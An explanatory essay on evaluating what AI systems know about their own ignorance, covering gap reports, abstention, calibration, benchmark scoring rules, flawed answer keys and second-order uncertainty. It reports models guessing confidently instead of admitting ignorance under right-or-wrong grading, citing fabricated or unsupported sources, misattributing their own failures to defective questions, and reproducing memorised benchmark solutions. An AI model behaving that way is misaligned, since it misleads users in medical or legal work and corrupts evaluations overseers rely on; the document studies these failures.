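# How to Evaluate What an AI System Knows About Its Own Ignorance When There Is No Answer Key

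## What is a system's representation of its own ignorance?

A language model can respond to a question with both an answer and an account of what it doesn't know. That account is the system's representation of its own ignorance, and it may be as short as "I don't know" or as long as a page of open questions. People who use AI systems for medical, legal or scientific work need it to know what to check before they act. Evaluating the account means finding out whether the system really lacks the knowledge it claims to lack, and whether it lacks any that it failed to mention. Testers normally grade a system against an answer key, a list of correct responses fixed before the test. An answer key for ignorance would have to list what the system doesn't know but should, and testers rarely have such a list.

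Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to review the evidence on the safety of a new blood-pressure drug. The system reads the published trials, concludes that the drug is safe for most adults, and appends a gap report, which lists what it does not know or could not establish. One entry notes that no trial enrolled pregnant women, so the risk in pregnancy is unknown. This is a known unknown because the system lacks the fact and represents itself as lacking it. Now suppose that a regulator's archive holds eleven reports of liver injury in patients who took the drug with a common antifungal. The system never retrieved the archive, and neither the review nor the gap report mentions liver injury, an omission that a pharmacologist who knew the archive would quickly notice. The liver injury is an unknown unknown because the system does not know about it and does not represent it as missing.

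Suppose, finally, that the drug slowly damages the heart valves of people who carry a certain gene variant, and that nobody has yet suspected it. For the system, this is another unknown unknown, like the liver injuries. But the person grading the gap report doesn't know about the valve damage either, so they can't mark the omission. If the system did list valve damage in carriers as an unexamined risk, the grader might well strike it out as padding.

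### The forms it can take

A gap report is the richest representation of a system's ignorance and the hardest to grade. Most research deals with simpler ones. A system can abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know. It can also attach a probability to a claim, such as 80% that the drug does not interact with aspirin. These probabilities can be checked for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims are true. If a system attaches 80% to each of a hundred claims and about eighty turn out true, it is well calibrated at that level. But good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives every day of the year a 1-in-365 chance of being a stranger's birthday is almost perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about the birthday. Calibration also does not cover claims the system never made, such as one about liver injury.

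A single probability also hides how much evidence lies behind it. Say the system puts a patient's chance of a rash at 5%. The figure might come from a trial with 40,000 patients, or from one with 40 patients of whom two had a rash. A second-order distribution, a spread of belief over the possible probabilities, separates the two cases. After the large trial the system's belief would sit between about 4.8% and 5.2%; after the small one it would stretch from below 1% to around 17%. The second spread is a confession of ignorance that the bare 5% leaves out. (How to score such a spread honestly is a harder problem than it looks.)

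Some signs of doubt never reach the text. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and it passes long lists of numbers, its hidden representations, from one stage of the computation to the next. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, list both among the internal signals that researchers use to derive a model's confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct. Whether such a signal counts as the system representing its ignorance is partly a question of definition. Either way, the signal doesn't help the hospital, which receives only the text.

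Ignorance also comes in different kinds, and a useful gap report would distinguish them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Uncertainty about a birthday is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and checking the birth certificate would remove it. Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric because it comes from chance in the outcome itself, and more information about the coin's fairness would not remove it. In medicine, uncertainty that seems aleatoric can turn out to be epistemic. If a few patients in every thousand developed valve damage, a doctor might attribute it to chance until somebody found the gene variant that explained it.

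Ren and colleagues make a more practical distinction between questions that lack the information needed for a unique answer and questions that have an answer the model cannot reach. They put more than 3,500 questions to 18 models and asked each model either to answer or to say which of these two problems prevented it from answering. They counted a question as beyond a model's limits if it was answerable and that model had failed it. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine how many of the relevant cases a model caught with how often its labels were right. On questions that demand knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at recognising defective questions and 29.0 at recognising its own limits, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0. Models that answered more accurately were not reliably better at recognising their limits. On reasoning problems, the largest Qwen3 model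 scored 84.8 at recognising its own limits, but its "thinking" variant, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.0 despite slightly better accuracy. Ren and colleagues suspect that models trained hard on reasoning come to assume that a solution must exist, and so label the question defective when they fail.

The same confusion can occur in a drug review. If the review says "The trials did not measure this" when the reviewer should have said "I could not find out whether the trials measured this," a hospital may ask for an expensive new trial when a morning in the library would have been enough.

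### When every question has a known answer

All of this is easiest to study when the examiner knows the one correct answer to each question. The model answers or abstains, and a grader checks any answer against the key. A wrong answer then shows that the model did not know something and did not admit it.

The grading method affects whether a model scores better by guessing or by admitting ignorance. Under plain accuracy, a right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.1 if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. A model that always signals its uncertainty correctly would therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model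 that guesses whenever it is unsure. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. Because developers tune their models to do well on such benchmarks, the benchmarks help perpetuate guessing.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. A right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, which is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.75.

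| Chance that the answer is right | Plain accuracy | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The entries are the expected score from answering; abstaining always scores 0. At 60% confidence, whether a model should answer depends entirely on the penalty for a wrong answer, so Kalai and colleagues insist that the instructions state it. Otherwise, a model that answers often and one that often abstains are following different assumed penalties, and the ranking between them is close to arbitrary. A tester can also vary the stated penalty and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises.

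### How current models do

The middle column of the table shows the scoring rule from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. The models work from memory, without search tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law, and a separate model classifies each reply as correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, along with 600 it had already made public, so the current scores are not comparable with those of the first edition.

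At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. A score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. But Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of the questions right. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

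These figures allow a further calculation. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46, must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly two thirds of the 32% for which it did not produce the right answer. Carbon's two figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon, in other words, gave noticeably fewer right answers and leads because it guessed so much less. At three points per wrong answer its score would fall only to about 45, and Fable's would fall to about 2. (This is a little unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more often had the instructions named the higher price.)

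The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own. In an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model could get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question. The net score has a milder form of the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in their original test.

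*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a drug review than a test of short factual questions is. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each of which starts a three-turn conversation. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge looks up the source and reads it. A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. On medical guidelines, 85.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed without web search and 29.2% failed with it. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, the figures were 74.0% and 48.8%. Newer models have since replaced both. The standard is strict, since a true claim with a bad citation counts as a failure, and the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

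In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues used the same wording to ask models about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and tended to guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. If they are right, obscure real studies pose a greater risk to a review of drug evidence than studies that do not exist.

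Neither benchmark tests for the omission that would hurt the hospital most. Fan and colleagues score up to five claims sampled from each response, so a safety review that never mentions liver injury loses no points for leaving it out. Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent derive their questions from authoritative publications, and the model can see from each question where to look for a gap. If someone at the hospital had asked whether the drug is safe to take with the antifungal, the system might have properly abstained, and a grader would have approved. But the hospital asked only whether the drug was safe. A system can therefore abstain well on every benchmark question and still leave the liver injuries out of its gap report, because for the report it also has to come up with the question, which nobody could have done for the heart valves.

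## Why is there no answer key for what a system should have known?

Suppose the hospital hires a pharmacologist to write an answer key for the gap report. Before the system runs, she must list everything it should know about the blood-pressure drug but won't. Her own knowledge is limited, the list has no natural end, people disagree about what "should" means, and the system may change before she has finished. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others.

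### The key stops where its writer's knowledge stops

Nobody can include the valve damage in an answer key, and the pharmacologist can include the liver injuries only if she knows the regulator's archive. If she has read only the published trials that the system has read, her key will omit the injuries, and a gap report that also omits them will get full marks.

Something close to this happened in a real drug-safety review. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University and inhaled hexamethonium, a drug that doctors had used against high blood pressure in the 1950s. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) recounts that her lungs were failing within 24 hours and that she died within a month. The investigator had to show that the drug was safe to inhale, and the hospital's review board, which approves research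 on people, had to check his case. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2001) found that neither had obtained the published literature linking hexamethonium to lung damage. Without that literature, the board could not identify what the investigator had missed.

### The list has no natural end

Even a pharmacologist who knew everything yet discovered about the drug would have to decide where to stop listing what is unknown about it. If the hospital's patients use 1,500 other medicines, there are 1,500 possible pairs that include the new drug, and more than 1.1 million combinations of it with two others. Trials will have examined a handful. Once doses, ages and kidney conditions are included, almost every combination is a gap in the system's knowledge. A complete gap report would be so long that no doctor would read it.

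So she has to choose, and a sensible choice depends on the reader. A maternity hospital would put the missing pregnancy data at the top, while a clinic for elderly men could leave it out. Her choice also affects the score. Suppose the system reports eight real gaps. If her key has ten entries, including those eight, the system has found 80% of them. If a more cautious colleague's key has forty entries, including the same eight, it has found only 20%, though neither key contains a mistake. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the related complaint that people use AI benchmarks to set minimum thresholds, even though the benchmarks rarely define what counts as adequate performance in a particular setting.

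One way to shorten the list is to keep only the gaps that could change the hospital's decision and weight them by the harm at stake. This works well enough for pregnancy, where the question is obvious. But to weigh the liver injuries, the pharmacologist needs some idea of how likely they are, and without the archive she has no reason to rank them above injuries to the pancreas.

### Three standards for "should have known"

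Even a complete list of relevant gaps would not show which of them the system is to blame for. In *Should have known*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2017) gives three conditions under which a person should have known a fact. Someone else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what the person knows; meeting that expectation requires knowing the fact; and the person doesn't know it. Goldberg thinks these conditions are uncontroversial. His contested claim is that all three can hold even when the person's evidence left them in no position to know the fact. For example, a doctor who stopped reading journals ten years ago may have no evidence of a newly discovered danger, but her patients can still say she should have known about it.

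Evidentialists disagree, because they hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the evidence the believer has. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, a reply to Goldberg, quotes Conee and Feldman, who wrote in 1985 that they were evaluating attitudes given the evidence one has, "however one came to possess that evidence". They accept that irresponsible conduct can lead to a justified belief. On their view, the lazy doctor's belief fits her evidence, so any criticism has to be of her reading habits.

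The dispute matters to a grader because the same omission gets different marks under different standards. The liver injuries illustrate this under three standards, if we suppose that the regulator's archive consists of scanned letters that no search engine indexes.

- Under an evidence standard, the grader looks at what the system had read. None of the trials mentioned liver injury, so the omission is not a failure. ("Evidence" has to mean what the system actually read. If it means whatever the system could have read, this becomes the search standard.)
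- Under a role standard, the grader looks at what the job requires. If hospitals expect a drug-safety reviewer to consult the regulator's reports, the omission is a failure, however awkward the archive is to use.
- Under a search standard, the grader considers what a reasonable search would have found. A reasonable search would have missed unindexed scans, so the omission is not a failure.

If the regulator indexes the scans next week, the omission will also count as a failure under the search standard, even though the system has not changed.

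English law has a version of the search standard. The *Limitation Act 1980* sets deadlines for lawsuits, and for many injury claims the time limit can run from when the claimant knows the relevant facts. Under section 14, that includes knowledge the claimant "might reasonably have been expected to acquire" from facts they could find out, alone or with expert advice that it was reasonable to seek. Solicitors Journal calls this constructive knowledge when discussing near-identical wording elsewhere in the Act. But a court may not treat a claimant as knowing a fact that only an expert could have uncovered if the claimant took all reasonable steps to get the advice and act on it. By analogy, a system that asked a competent pharmacologist about liver effects and got a wrong answer would have a defence.

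Courts decide case by case what a claimant should have known. The PNBA (2014), an association of professional-negligence barristers, summarises a Court of Appeal case about an investor who put £65,000 into a bond and lost heavily in the credit crunch. One issue was how her naivety affected what she could reasonably be expected to find out. She lost the case, but only after lawyers had argued over her particular circumstances. The pharmacologist has to make the same kind of judgement in advance, for every line of her answer key.

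The hexamethonium case shows how hard that would be. According to White, the investigator searched PubMed and one current textbook and found no warning in either. That is a fair defence under the evidence standard. Under the search standard, people who examined the case disagreed about the facts. OHRP wrote that the toxicity data were "readily available via routine MEDLINE and Internet database searches" and in recent textbooks. But White notes that the coverage of PubMed, which draws mainly on MEDLINE, began in the mid-1960s, and the crucial articles dated from the 1950s. Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?* reprints a passage by Perkins, who thought the evidence was easy to find but also reported the Baltimore Sun's conclusion that the investigator had made "a good-faith effort".

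The role standard was also in dispute. In a report from the Department of Health and Human Services (2001), an inspector faulted the investigator for not applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use hexamethonium as an investigational drug. The university answered, in *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001), that he and the review board had both believed an application unnecessary, partly because the study examined basic physiology and did not test a treatment. If he had applied, he might well have learned of the FDA's records. White notes that the agency cited the drug's "substantial potential toxicity" when it withdrew its approval in 1972.

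The role standard is even looser for an AI system. In *Normative expectations in epistemology* (2021), Goldberg lists professional and institutional expectations, along with expectations of having consulted experts, among those that bear on what a person ought to know. Doctors acquire many of these through training and licensing. A hospital might assume that an AI reviewer with web access has looked everywhere, while its vendor promised only a summary of published trials. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by stating the standard in the instructions, much as Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, a grader can apply the standard "List every gap that a search of these five databases would reveal", though the resulting score would cover only those five databases.

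### The key goes out of date

Suppose the pharmacologist finishes her key in January, when the system has no access to a database of drug interactions. She rightly gives credit for the entry "I could not check interactions with antifungals." In March the hospital connects the database. If the system still makes the same entry, it still earns credit under the old key, even though it could have checked with one query. New evidence can also make the key outdated. Once a trial in pregnant women reports its results, a system that still claims there is no such trial is wrong. Schwartz and colleagues note that benchmarks use static datasets and can lag behind new capabilities.

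Training can spoil a key in another way, because the model may learn its contents. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and requires it to write the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memories of the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's model did so from a task's identification number alone. A model trained on the pharmacologist's key could likewise name liver injury with antifungals because the key included it, without noticing that its evidence was missing anything.

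Keeping the key secret helps against memorisation, but the pharmacologist still has to revise the key whenever the system's access changes, as it does with the new database.

### Errors in the keys that exist

Even when experts know the subject and the answers are fixed, they often can't write a reliable key. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, with answers that a computer can check. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, an update released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

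SWE-bench Verified had also been carefully vetted. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI settled on 500. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 of these that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole set is probably lower, since OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the 500.

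The faults resemble the pharmacologist's difficulties. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the automated tests that served as the key accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task had asked for. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests checked whether three bugs had been fixed.

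Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

Errors like these can make a knowledgeable system look ignorant. Ren and colleagues, for example, infer a model's limits from the questions it fails. If the model is right and the key is wrong, a test like theirs counts the correct answer as a gap in the model's knowledge, and the model's justified confidence looks like a failure to admit ignorance.

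An answer key listing gaps in knowledge would be harder to correct than a mathematics answer key. When a strong model keeps giving an answer that contradicts the mathematics key, someone may recheck the key. If the list of gaps is missing an entry, there is no such contradiction to prompt a check. A system might report the missing gap, but the grader would discover the omission only by investigating that report.

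### Gaps that can be checked after all

However, graders can check many gaps without an answer key. They can check a claim in the gap report that no trial enrolled pregnant women by reading the trials' enrolment criteria. They can check a claim that the system did not open the regulator's archive by reading its retrieval log. Testers can also create a known gap by withholding a document from the system.

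The most useful entries of this kind describe where the system looked. Suppose the hexamethonium investigator had written, "I searched PubMed, which begins in the mid-1960s, for a drug that doctors used in the 1950s." The review board could have seen the problem without knowing about lung damage, confirmed the dates in a few minutes, and sent him to an older index. A grader can therefore identify many gaps without knowing the missing fact, provided they know which records might contain it and whether the system consulted them.

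This stops working when the records are incomplete. According to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*, the investigator had cited a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco, as his main evidence that people could safely inhale large doses of hexamethonium. Six volunteers received the drug. One withdrew with a headache, and another went to the emergency room with chest tightness and shortness of breath. The researchers attributed neither illness to hexamethonium and left both out of their published report, so no literature search could have found them. Someone could have telephoned the university to ask about unreported illnesses, but a grader would have needed a reason to expect that call.

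Even the full records would not have settled the most important question, which was whether the volunteer in the emergency room had reacted to the drug. Doctors at the time concluded that the volunteer probably had viral pneumonia. In 2001 Homer Boushey, who had helped conduct the study, said he still did not know whether it had been a drug reaction. Nobody had established the answer by then, so checking documents could not supply it.

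The cases run from fully checkable to not checkable at all:

1. The system had a document and did not open it. The log settles this, and the tester needs no medical knowledge.
2. No trial enrolled pregnant women. A tester can confirm this by reading the trials, provided that the list of trials is complete.
3. A published report exists and the system missed it, as the investigator missed the articles from the 1950s. A second searcher can produce the report, but whether missing it was a failure depends on the standard.
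4. The record exists in private hands, like the notes on the 1978 volunteers. A tester can mark the gap only if the owner discloses the record.
5. People know the question and nobody knows the answer, as with the cause of the 1978 illness. A tester can check that the gap report raises the question. If the system also gives a spread of probabilities, scoring it honestly runs into a mathematical obstacle.
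6. Nobody has thought of the question, as with the valve damage. No tester can mark its absence. The gap report might still note that no trial examined patients' hearts after the first year, which a tester could confirm from the trials without ever suspecting the valves.

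## Can a scoring rule reward an honest report of ignorance?

Suppose the hospital's system assigns a 5% chance to a patient getting a rash from the new drug. The hospital wants it to report 5%, not a lower number to reassure or a higher one to protect the vendor. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually assigns. Such rules exist for single probabilities and are easy to use. But the hospital would also like to know whether the 5% is based on data from 40,000 patients or 40. If the tester sees only one outcome per patient, no scoring rule can make the honest answer to that question the only one with the best expected score.

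The Brier score is the best-known proper rule. If the system reports a probability *q*, its penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the patient gets the rash and *q*² when the patient doesn't. If the system's true belief is *p*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. With a belief of 5%, the expected penalty is 0.0475 for reporting 5%, 0.05 for reporting zero, and 0.07 for reporting 20%.

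Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, the system's expected penalty would be 0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.95*q*, or 0.05 + 0.9*q*. This is lowest when *q* = 0, so the system would do best by reporting that a rash was impossible.

### One outcome per case

A second-order distribution would show the hospital how much evidence lies behind the 5%. A coin gives the simplest example of why scoring one is difficult. A mint worker who pressed the coin is sure that its chance of heads is exactly 1/2. A tourist who found it in a drawer has no idea what the chance is, so he spreads his belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Both say 50% when asked for a single probability of heads.

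Several research groups have trained models to report a spread of probabilities, scoring each spread by averaging the penalties for the probabilities in it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that this method rewards false certainty. Under an averaged Brier penalty, the tourist's even spread receives a penalty of 1/3 whichever way the coin lands. If the tourist pretends to be as sure as the mint worker, the penalty falls to 1/4. More evidence doesn't fix this. After three heads in four tosses, or 3,000 in 4,000, the report with the lowest average penalty is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 75%.

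One repair is to penalize reports that depart from an even spread. The amount of doubt reported then depends on how heavily the tester weights that penalty. Bengs and colleagues warn that the tester may be imposing uncertainty on the learner instead of measuring how much it has.

A cleverer rule might have escaped both problems, so Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for one, and reached a negative result. The core of it takes a few lines. Any rule must assign a reported spread *R* one penalty for heads, *L*(*R*, heads), and one for tails, *L*(*R*, tails). If the coin's chance of heads is *θ*, the expected penalty is

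*θL*(*R*, heads) + (1 − *θ*)*L*(*R*, tails).

The forecaster doesn't know *θ*, and so averages this expression over their belief about it. Since *θ* is never squared or otherwise transformed, averaging just replaces it with its mean, *m*:

*mL*(*R*, heads) + (1 − *m*)*L*(*R*, tails).

The expected penalty for a given report depends only on the mean of the belief, not its shape. The mint worker and the tourist both have a mean of 1/2, so they expect the same penalty from any given report. If reporting certainty is the single best choice for the mint worker, it is for the tourist too, even though the tourist would be lying. The same applies to a 5% estimate based on 40,000 patients and one based on 40, provided the two beliefs have the same mean.

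A rule can at least avoid punishing the tourist. The tester could apply the Brier score to the mean of the reported spread and ignore the rest. Honesty would then cost nothing, but it would gain nothing either, since every spread with a mean of 1/2 would get the same score. (The theorem that Bengs and colleagues print excludes even rules of this kind. That seems too strong, because the Brier score of the mean meets one of their two sets of conditions and never makes honesty the worse choice. They also say that their two sets of conditions don't cover every case. The argument from the mean does cover every case, as long as the tester wants honesty to be strictly better.)

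Bengs and colleagues trace the difficulty to a mismatch between the tourist's belief, which is about chances, and the tester's evidence, which is only heads or tails. To grade the belief directly, the tester would need a sample of chances, and a coin has just one. There is also no correct amount of doubt to compare the report with, even when the tester knows everything about the coin. In their earlier paper, Bengs and colleagues point out that a learner's epistemic uncertainty depends on its assumptions and prior knowledge. A learner with a more flexible set of hypotheses will be more uncertain, even with the same data.

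### Two tosses of the same coin

The obstacle shrinks if the tester can toss each coin twice. The mint worker expects the two tosses to agree half the time. The tourist expects them to agree two-thirds of the time, because a coin with chance *θ* of heads gives matching tosses with probability *θ*² + (1 − *θ*)², which averages 2/3 over an even spread of *θ*. To the tourist, a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the tourist's forecast of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3, while the mint worker's forecast stays at 1/2.

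| Result of two tosses | Mint worker's forecast | Tourist's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A tester can treat the pair as one event with four possible results and apply the Brier score by adding up the squared errors over all four. Each forecaster now expects a lower penalty for an honest forecast than for copying the other. The tourist expects 0.722 for the honest forecast and 0.75 for copying the mint worker, while the mint worker expects 0.75 for the honest forecast and 0.778 for copying the tourist.

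The tester can also check who is right. If the drawer holds 100 coins and all are fair, about 50 of the pairs will agree, give or take five. If the coins' biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 67 will agree. In the first case the tourist's honest forecast scores worse than the mint worker's, as it should, because the mint worker knew more.

A forecast for two tosses can reveal the variance of a belief but not its full shape, because the expected rate of agreement is *m*² + (1 − *m*)² plus twice the variance, where *m* is the mean. Suppose a collector thinks that every coin in the drawer has either a 21% or a 79% chance of heads, with the two types equally common. This belief has the same mean and variance as the tourist's, so it gives the same forecast for pairs. Their forecasts first differ at four tosses, where the tourist expects all four to agree 40% of the time and the collector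 expects 38.9%. The tester would need several thousand coins to detect that difference.

### Several labels for each case

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a general test based on repeated outcomes. Its running example is a model that looks at X-rays and predicts whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives 50% to a large group of scans that it can't tell apart. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. With one doctor's label per scan, the tester gets half yes and half no in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, the ambiguous group produces yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, while in the clear-cut group the two labels always match.

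A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a given spread of probabilities, the true probabilities have that same spread. In the ambiguous group, every case has a true probability of 50%, so the right spread puts all its weight on 50%. In the clear-cut group, the true probability is 0% for half the cases and 100% for the other half, so the right spread puts half its weight on each. A model can satisfy ordinary calibration by reporting just 50% in both groups.

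Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a higher-order calibrated model correctly divides its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is one bit at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. In the ambiguous group, the model would report one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. In the clear-cut group, it would report the reverse, so a hospital would know that a better model could help. The proof makes no assumption about how the scans and labels arise. But it guarantees a correct division only on average over each group, so a group of mostly ambiguous scans can still include a perfectly clear one.

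This approach needs more than one label per case. Two are enough to measure the variance, and for one common measure of uncertainty, based on the Brier score, the variance is enough to separate the epistemic part from the aleatoric. Estimating the full shape of the spread takes many more labels. Ahdritz and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, and with 100 yes-or-no labels per case it still allows an average error of about five percentage points in the probabilities. Many cases are also needed. By their formula, estimating the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1 on their distance measure, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,000 twice-labelled scans in each group.

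The labels must also be independent. If two radiologists learned the same mistake from the same teacher, they'll give an ambiguous scan the same label, and the tester will conclude that the scan is clear.

Some outcomes can't be repeated. A patient who takes the drug either gets a rash or doesn't, and nobody can rerun the week to see whether the result would be the same. Ahdritz and colleagues name health outcomes as a limit of their method and argue that this limit is inherent to the task. The hospital could count the rashes among all patients to whom the system gives a 5% risk, but that would check only the average. It wouldn't show whether every patient has a 5% risk or whether one in twenty carries a gene that makes a rash certain.

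### Letting the model peek

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the two-label case, which Ahdritz and colleagues later extended. It compares a model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by peeking, so how much a peek changes a forecast measures ignorance. Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other.

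The measure is the probability that the model gives to an answer, multiplied by the amount that probability rises once the model has seen the same answer from someone else. For the tourist's prediction of heads, this is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2), or 1/12, which is exactly the variance of an even spread. For the mint worker it is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated in the ordinary sense on pairs, this calculation gives the true variance of the probabilities across the cases that the model can't distinguish. Ordinary proper scoring rules work for pairs, so the training needs no special second-order rule.

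Johnson and colleagues contrast training on pairs of answers with methods trained on one answer per question. In a demonstration with a large training set, an ensemble (several separately trained models whose disagreement measures doubt) became confident in a region where it had missed the pattern in the data. A model trained to report its own spread gave high uncertainty even where it fitted the data well. Johnson and colleagues report that training on pairs gave better estimates on ambiguous images that several people had labelled. In an artificial language task, their method also detected false statements, although the training data contained none.

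A tester who can't retrain a language model can still try something similar. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues put a possible answer into the prompt, sometimes many times, and ask the question again. They compare the probabilities of two candidate answers before and after. When they told a model 100 times that another answer for the capital of the UK was Paris, the probability of London fell only from almost 100% to about 96%. For Ireland's national instrument, the probability of the harp started at 93.6% but fell almost to zero after repeated mentions of the uilleann pipes. When a question had several right answers, such as naming a city in the UK, repeating one of them left the others fairly likely.

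Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues assume that correct answers to the same question don't depend on one another. If so, the dependence between a model's successive answers gives a lower limit on how far the model is from the truth. A high limit is a reason for suspicion, but a low one doesn't show that the model is right. A model that is confident in a wrong date may repeat it whatever the prompt contains, and would then show no dependence at all. Johnson and colleagues take the peeks they use in training from real answers, but here the model supplies its own, so nothing from outside can correct a confident mistake.

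### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

Even with plenty of outcomes, a tester who doesn't know how predictable a process is can mistake ignorance for expertise. Suppose a machine alternates between heads and tails forever. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated, because half the results are heads, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every result.

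The Brier score separates these two people, with 0.25 per toss for the one who says 50% and zero for the one who noticed the pattern. But the tester can only make that comparison if someone who noticed the pattern is also forecasting. Otherwise the tester has only the score of 0.25, which is also what the best possible forecaster would get on a fair coin.

The tester might check calibration separately on odd-numbered and even-numbered tosses, which would expose "always 50%" on this machine. But economists who study the testing of experts have mostly found that even many such checks would not expose every ignorant forecaster. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) cites a line of work on forecasters who succeed without knowing the underlying probabilities, including papers by Foster and Vohra (1998), Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), and Olszewski and Sandroni (from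 2007 on).

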